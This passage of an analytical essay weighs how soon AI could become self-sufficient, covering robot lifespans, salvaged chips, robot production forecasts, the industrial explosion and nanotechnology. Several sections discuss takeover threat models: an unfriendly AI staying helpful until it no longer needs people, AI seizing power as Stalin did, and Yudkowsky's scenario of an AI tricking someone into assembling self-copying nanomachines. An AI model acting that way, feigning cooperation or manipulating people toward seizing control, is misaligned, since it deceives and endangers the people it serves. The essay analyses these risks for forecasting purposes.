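A robot's working life, L, ends only when the robot is beyond repair, so it can continue through frequent breakdowns. Extra repairs reduce f, the share of time spent building, but may increase L by a larger proportion. If extra maintenance cut the 2,000-hour robots' building time from 50% to 40% but made them last 6,000 hours, R would rise from 0.67 to 1.6.

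The formula can also account for the objection about declining quality. Suppose the first robots last 6,000 hours, but each generation lasts 20% less than the one before. R starts at 2, then falls to 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82. The population grows to about four times its original size, then shrinks, and by the eighth generation it is smaller than when it started. A few years of growth would therefore not show that a population could sustain itself.

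Robots that build their own replacements would not necessarily get worse with each generation. Each robot would be built from the same digital plans, so a worn elbow in one would not be copied into the next. Worse tools could still produce worse robots, but engineers have repeatedly used crude tools to make more precise ones. It is unclear whether scavenging robots could do the same, since that would depend on their hands and the materials they had.

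A very small population might die out by bad luck even if R is well above 1. For example, each robot might have a one-in-three chance of breaking before it builds anything and otherwise build three successors, for an average of 2. If these chances are independent, a population that starts with one robot has a 37% chance of eventually dying out. With two robots the chance is 13%, and with ten it is about 1 in 23,000. Byrnes's two robots would be at serious risk, but an AI that began with a warehouse full of robots would not have this problem.

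### The supply of old chips

Robots could multiply for years and still run out of chips. Suppose the AI can find 100 million usable chips, each robot needs one, and a chip lasts ten years in use. That supply could keep ten million robots running for 100 years, but 100 million robots would use it up in ten. If each robot needed eight chips, even ten million robots could run for only 12.5 years. These figures ignore chips that deteriorate in storage, so the supply would run out sooner.

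The AI could to some extent control how long its existing chips lasted by limiting its population, but a smaller population would have fewer workers for the hardest job, making new chips. In another discussion, one commenter imagined being a mind in a computer with 10,000 robots to control, and thought it would still be hard to last more than a few years and eventually make chips. A critic asked why all those robots would break beyond repair, and pointed out that the AI would have a whole planet's chips to use and perhaps centuries to learn.

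Byrnes thinks a basic chip industry could be much simpler than the present one, which companies have designed to keep costs low. His example is a machine that draws circuits directly on the wafer with a beam of electrons. Such machines exist and can draw very fine patterns, but they are so slow that he imagines using millions of them in huge warehouses. An AI with no competitors might build that many, even though no company would pay for them.

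In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, using second-hand equipment. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and Zeloof could buy his materials from suppliers, which an AI could not do if everyone vanished. His chip suggests that a scavenging AI could make simple electronics for its robots long before it could make the kind of chips it runs on.

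If everyone vanished tomorrow, AI would almost certainly not recover. The most capable models run in data centres that depend on the grid, and nobody has shown a robot that can build a working copy of itself from salvaged parts, so R is effectively zero. Byrnes's case concerns a future system, and it is plausible if one mind needs only a chip or two and the robots of that time are durable. The second condition is easier to test now, because companies could publish how long their robots last and how much of the work of building new ones those robots can do.

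### Whether AI would keep people because it needs them

Some people find this dependence reassuring. *One does not simply replace the humans* argues that people are as dominant in the physical world as AI is in the digital one, so a rational AI would cooperate with them. People will work for money or for a cause, and an AI could offer both. The more useful it made itself, the more data centres and power stations people would build for it. Even an AI that wanted to leave people behind might do best by working with them, for example on machines that could make copies of themselves on the Moon.

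By this argument, an AI has a good reason to cooperate with people for now. But a reader replied that an unfriendly AI would cooperate for the same reason, and would keep checking whether it was self-sufficient enough to stop. People couldn't tell a friendly AI from an unfriendly one by how helpful it was, since both would be helpful for as long as they needed people.

Working horses are a discouraging precedent, because being necessary for thousands of years did not protect them once they were no longer needed. Around 1920, Americans fed and sheltered about 25 million horses and mules because farms and deliveries depended on them. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over, only about three million were left.

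*One does not simply replace the humans* also argues that while an AI waited, other AIs would appear, and those that benefited from people might defend them. That could happen, but the paper gives no argument for its claim that an AI determined to save people is as likely as one determined to kill them. Several AIs might also agree to share a world without people if each expected to do better that way.

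A different objection is that people would always contribute something that machines lacked. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, disputes this for superintelligence. It also uses the example of chess, where a human partner is now a handicap. It adds that an AI that wanted a variety of opinions could design a variety of AI minds, which might differ from one another more than people do. Chess is a poor guide to pipe repairs, but the argument is reasonable for an AI that already has good robots. Someone who thinks people will always be needed has to name a job that no machine could ever do as cheaply.

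An AI might also take control long before it could do without people. *Foom & Doom 1* mentions a scenario in which AIs take power first and people spend the next few decades building ever more chips and robots for them. Byrnes has compared this with Stalin, who could not have run the Soviet economy or beaten the Russian people in a fight by himself. Stalin gained power through strategy and allies, and millions of people obeyed him even though together they might have stopped him. The sceptical reader from the exchange about solar panels agreed that a successful AI takeover would probably look like this, but noted that Stalin took over a country with people and industry rather than building a civilisation from nothing. An AI that ruled people would also start with an existing workforce and industry.

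An AI that needed people would not necessarily need all of them or treat them well. If it needed 50 million workers, that would be about 0.6% of the people now alive. Those workers would have some bargaining power because they could refuse to repair the power stations, but only if enough refused together and the AI could not replace or frighten them one at a time.

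## How quickly self-sufficiency could come

Forecasts of when AI could do without people differ by decades, partly because forecasters measure from different starting points. "Rapidly" can mean soon after some AI has the necessary abilities, or soon from now. If the abilities arrived in 2060 and self-sufficiency followed in 2062, the change would be rapid only in the first sense.

### The forecasts

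In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everybody in the first quarter of 2036, the AIs could probably keep living and growing for centuries. She gave the same ten-year figure when she compared forecasts with Lee, who put the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

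Most of the ten years in Cotra's forecast is time spent waiting for better AI. In an October 2025 interview, summarised in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (Wiblin, 2026), she expected that in the early 2030s AI would surpass the best human experts at every remote computer task. Such systems could use human labour to build robots for themselves. Within another one or two years, they could be running chip factories, doing repairs and gathering raw materials without people.

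In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she divides that wait into steps. She expects AI research to reach adequacy, when machines could just about continue it without people, in the next couple of years. Parity might follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within a year after that. She thinks the resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. After that, self-sufficiency would mainly require putting AI to work in enough places and making enough robots.

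Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype of a robot with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. His median of 50 years therefore suggests that he expects the prototype in about 30 to 40 years, although subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate. Cotra and Lee seem to disagree more about how soon there will be a robot worth mass-producing than about how fast factories can grow.

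The newest detailed estimate is in Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026). He calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, but that today's economy would need several years for its first doubling. He doesn't predict when AGI will arrive, saying nobody knows whether it will be 2030 or 2050. His estimate isn't entirely independent of Cotra's view, since he works at Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker where she was a senior adviser in 2025.

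### From 10,000 robots a year to 100 million

Cotra told Lee that companies were making about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. Raising that to 100 million a year would be a 10,000-fold increase, or 13.3 doublings. That would take about 13 years at one doubling a year and less than seven at two. Whether ordinary exponential growth could reach that level within Cotra's ten years therefore depends on the doubling time.

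In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked for realistic doubling times. They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because it began with tiny numbers and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They have more confidence in the trend for four-legged robots, which companies buy for inspection and security. Companies made about 81,000 of these in 2025, and production was doubling every ten months.

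They also studied products for which demand suddenly jumped, mostly because of wars. *The industrial explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, cites the peacetime growth of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which doubled about every two years. The table applies these rates to humanoids.

| If humanoid production grew like | Doubling time | Time from 10,000 to 100 million a year |
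|---|---|---|
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 5 months | 6 years |
| Humanoids, 2022–2025 | 6 months | 7 years |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 8 months | 9 years |
| Four-legged robots, 2022–2025 | 10 months | 11 years |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 13 months | 14 years |
| Western artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 16 months | 17 years |
| Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars | about 2 years | 27 years |

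The faster rows are probably optimistic, because no wartime boom lasted 13 doublings. Governments ordered car factories to make military vehicles, and output fell sharply when the orders stopped. But a robot that could do most manual work would have far more buyers than a tank. Denain and Rivière are unsure whether their cases make robot production look too fast or too slow.

They also checked which parts would run out and found that the scarcest are precision reducers, sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If the makers of the scarcest types sold only to humanoid companies, they could currently supply enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers each. Building factories also causes delays, since a new one takes at least six to nine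 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

Denain and Rivière then imagine that, at the end of 2027, robots become able to do most manual work and demand for them jumps. They think companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year three years later, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. If production then doubled every year, 10 million would become 100 million during 2034, and 3 million would do so by early 2036. Both dates are just within Cotra's ten years. But this timetable depends on having very capable robots by the end of 2027, and each year of delay would add about a year. It also leaves out robots that help to build robots, which would speed up production.

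AI might need only about 13 million robots, rather than 100 million. If each worked 140 hours a week, they could match the hours of the 47 million people in the six industries closest to AI production, assuming those people work 40-hour weeks. Reaching 13 million robots instead of 100 million would take about three fewer doublings. This estimate assumes each robot is as fast and skilful as a person, and it leaves out everyone who supplies those industries.

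The number of robots in use also depends on how long they last. If production doubles every year and no robot wears out, there will be 100 million in use about a year before factories are making 100 million a year. If each robot lasts only a year, the number in use will never exceed one year's production.

### Sidewalk robots and Waymo

Lee distrusts smooth curves because he has seen promising robots spread slowly. In about 2020 he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back, and doesn't think they needed a major breakthrough.

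His other example is Waymo, which has working driverless cars but will need years to replace most taxis, because it has to build cars and get permission from regulators. The slow part was making the cars reliable enough. Google started the project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo's later growth supports Cotra's view better than his. By the company's own count, paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 a week in April 2025, doubling about every five months.

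Starship's slow growth may be weak evidence about humanoids, since delivering a lunch earns very little and replacing a worker could save a lot. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. But a robot that wore out after 30 days would have done at most $21,600 worth of work and would lose money. This is why Lee cares so much about repairs, and why a robot whose elbow motor failed every week would not sell, however good its software was.

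*A 2032 Takeoff Story* is an imagined scenario in which household robots reach Waymo's 2025 stage of reliability and adoption between 2028 and 2030. Cotra's forecast depends on something like this happening, but the scenario isn't evidence that it will.

### An economy that builds its own workers

The arithmetic so far has been for robot factories run by people. If robots could run them, each robot could help make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar call the resulting growth an "industrial explosion", and Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes three phases of it. In the first, AI directs human workers, who would still be essential. In the second, robots and factories build more of themselves, and in the third, machines make things with atomic precision.

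Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could double what individual workers produce by directing them well, and then triple output by running firms better. They base this partly on differences in productivity between workers and between firms. In mostly manual jobs, for example, an outstanding worker produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as an average one. The combined sixfold gain would happen only once, and they doubt that it would make robot production double six times as fast, because new factories take time to build.

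For the second phase, they estimate how long a dollar's worth of factories and machines would take to produce a dollar's worth of output. With present physical technology and plentiful AI labour, they get roughly a year. If all of that output went into more factories and machines, the stock would double in about that time. Overall, they are more cautious and think the first doublings would probably take a few years each.

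Binder reaches a similar figure with a more detailed calculation. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity an aluminium smelter needs and how much aluminium an aircraft maker needs. Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also found a way to calculate how fast such an economy could grow at most. Binder applies that method to an economy where robots do all the work and finds that output could double about every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays.

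Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If an automated economy reinvested only half its output, Binder's estimated doubling time would rise to 20 months. Giving up fossil fuels would bring it closer to two years. Growth would also start slowly, because there are few robots now and few machines to make them. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

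Doublings might also get shorter, because manufacturers usually become more efficient as they produce more. Davidson and Hadshar's middle assumption is that producing a thousand times as many robots would cut the doubling time to a tenth, so each doubling would take about a fifth less time than the one before. If the first took two years, 13 doublings would take about nine years instead of 26. Their most cautious assumption gives about 13 years.

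The same method gives stranger results over longer periods. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the earth could power 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times as many as companies have ever made. By the time there were that many, their cautious assumption implies a doubling time of a few days, the middle one a few hours, and the aggressive one less than a second. No factory could build a second factory in under a second, so at least the aggressive assumption must fail before that point. The method is more useful for the first few doublings, which are the ones that matter for self-sufficiency.

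### Mines, sunlight and the last tasks

Readers of *The industrial explosion* objected that a robot economy would run short of materials. One pointed out that a new mine typically takes more than ten years to get from exploration to a feasibility study, nearly two more for planning and permits, and then 2.6 years to build. Davidson replied that the number of robots could still double every year with a three-year construction time, as long as builders opened eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. That is correct, but builders would have to know where to dig and start most of those mines before the robots that needed the ore existed.

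Another reader objected that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another, so a factory that ran only on its own panels couldn't double in less than a year. This seems right for the panels in the studies the reader cited, but it isn't a law of physics. A different reader mentioned duckweed, a floating plant that runs on sunlight and can double in a few days. Binder has also designed a minimal solar power system, not yet built, for an economy with plentiful robot labour, and he calculates that it could double within weeks.

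Davidson raised a different problem with his own estimate, which assumes that people reinvest all output. They now reinvest about 20%, and if that continued, the number of robots would take five times as long to double.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario AI 2027, thinks the estimate is too slow. He argues that a superintelligence would learn more than people do from each robot it made, just as a modern engineer can design a working rope bridge at the first attempt while earlier builders had to fail many times. Davidson expects this to be mainly a one-time gain. If an AI learned ten times as much from each robot, it might reach a given doubling time with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, and then improve at the usual rate.

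The most important objection to quick self-sufficiency is that some tasks may resist automation. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. He expects the remaining tasks to be automated by then.

That answers the question about growth well, but not the one about self-sufficiency. An economy 20 times as large as today's would still stop if people did an essential 5% of the work and then disappeared. Binder thinks even more people than now might work in factories early in the boom. His tables can't show when robots could replace the last of those workers, because they record what industries buy from one another, not whether a robot could do a particular job.

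### Machines the size of cells

AI might not need millions of robots if it invents something very different. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra, who expects that a civilisation of superhuman AIs would probably develop "molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably work something out, but he thinks it might take decades.

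In 2022, Yudkowsky described a fast version of this route, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades somebody who doesn't know its plans to mix the proteins. The proteins assemble into a tiny factory, which builds machines that resemble bacteria but are much tougher. These machines run on sunlight and copy themselves using common elements from the air. If such machines were possible and could also do computing, an AI would no longer need mines, chip factories or power stations.

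Scientists have argued for decades about whether anything like this could work. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which proposed "assemblers" that would build objects by precisely guiding chemical reactions. In 2001 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley raised two objections. He argued that an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and could not be released.

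Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of that kind. He pointed to ribosomes, which build proteins in cells by following genetic instructions. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes need water, so they can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his assemblers would bring reactive molecules together mechanically and wouldn't need water. Their public exchange ended in 2003 without agreement.

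Smalley had a strong case against machines that pick up single atoms and put them anywhere, but bacteria show that some self-copying molecular machines are possible. Drexler's calculations make other kinds seem possible too, but a design on paper can have problems that chemists would discover only by trying to build it.

Chemists have still not built anything close to an assembler. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester announced an artificial molecule that moved along a track and joined three amino acids in a set order, much more slowly than a ribosome would. Biologists are further ahead because they can start with living organisms. In 2016 a team led by Craig Venter made a bacterium with only 473 genes, but didn't know what 149 of them did. In 2025 researchers in California used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300, and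 16 worked. Those designs were based on an existing virus and needed living bacteria to copy them, so designing a new organism that could replace a chip factory would be far harder.

One reader of *The industrial explosion* suggested growing living robots from insects, an option somewhere between robots and molecular machines. If a thousand "fruit flies" weighing a milligram each doubled in number every two days, after about 100 days they would weigh as much as ten billion 100-kilogram robots. The flies would then combine and change into larger bodies, as a caterpillar changes into a butterfly. The arithmetic is correct, but a billion tonnes of flies would need an enormous amount of food. Davidson added that metamorphosis changes one animal rather than merging millions, that larger, more complex organisms reproduce more slowly, and that it is unclear how an AI would tell the creatures what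 to do.

Epoch AI says that almost nobody has estimated how hard such technologies would be to develop. It suggests choosing a technology, specifying how many AIs there are and what they can do, and estimating how long they would need. The only public example it knows of is Binder's work on energy. Without more studies like this, Cotra's estimate of a year or two and Lee's estimate of decades are both little more than guesses. Cotra is probably right that the chance of a fast molecular route isn't negligible, but the slow experiments it would need are a reason not to put that chance above half.

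### Who would pay to replace the last workers

Even if machines could do all the work, companies would have to choose to use them. Cotra expects the AI industry to do so within a couple of years of being able to. In Planned Obsolescence she argues that the industry likes new technology and faces less regulation than businesses that sell to the public. If suppliers were slow to automate, AI companies could take over that work themselves. She also expects earlier AI systems to already be in use throughout the industry, so newer ones could replace them quickly.

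Whether people keep the leftover tasks, as Lee expects, depends on the cost of replacing the workers. Suppose the leftover work at a valve factory costs $20,000 a year in wages. A custom-built machine might cost $500,000 and take 25 years to pay for itself, so the owner would keep the worker. A general-purpose robot that cost $30,000 and could do the same work would pay for itself in 18 months. Lee can therefore be right about incentives until such a robot exists, and Cotra can be right once it does.

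AI could become self-sufficient without anyone wanting it to, since each company could replace its own workers to save money. But savings alone may not lead companies to replace everyone. A company that has cut its staff from 200 to four has little more to save, and may keep those four in case something goes wrong. Binder thinks competition would overcome such caution, because countries that refused to automate would fall behind those that did. This is a good reason to expect a great deal of automation, but a weaker reason to expect that no essential job anywhere would still need a person.

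### What to watch

Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what would show, in the next two or three years, whether robots are on a fast path:

- **Production of humanoids.** If the 16,000 made in 2025 doubled every year, there would be about 130,000 in 2028. Doubling every six months would bring the number to about a million. Repeat orders from companies that use the robots for ordinary work would mean more than sales to laboratories.
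- **Hands and other physical abilities.** Cotra would like to see a graph of how robot hands improve.
- **Control in unfamiliar places.** In 2025 Google DeepMind showed robots coping with small changes around them. Cotra expects this to improve noticeably within a couple of years.
- **Cost and repairs.** Lee gives these particular weight.

Cotra says she would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong.
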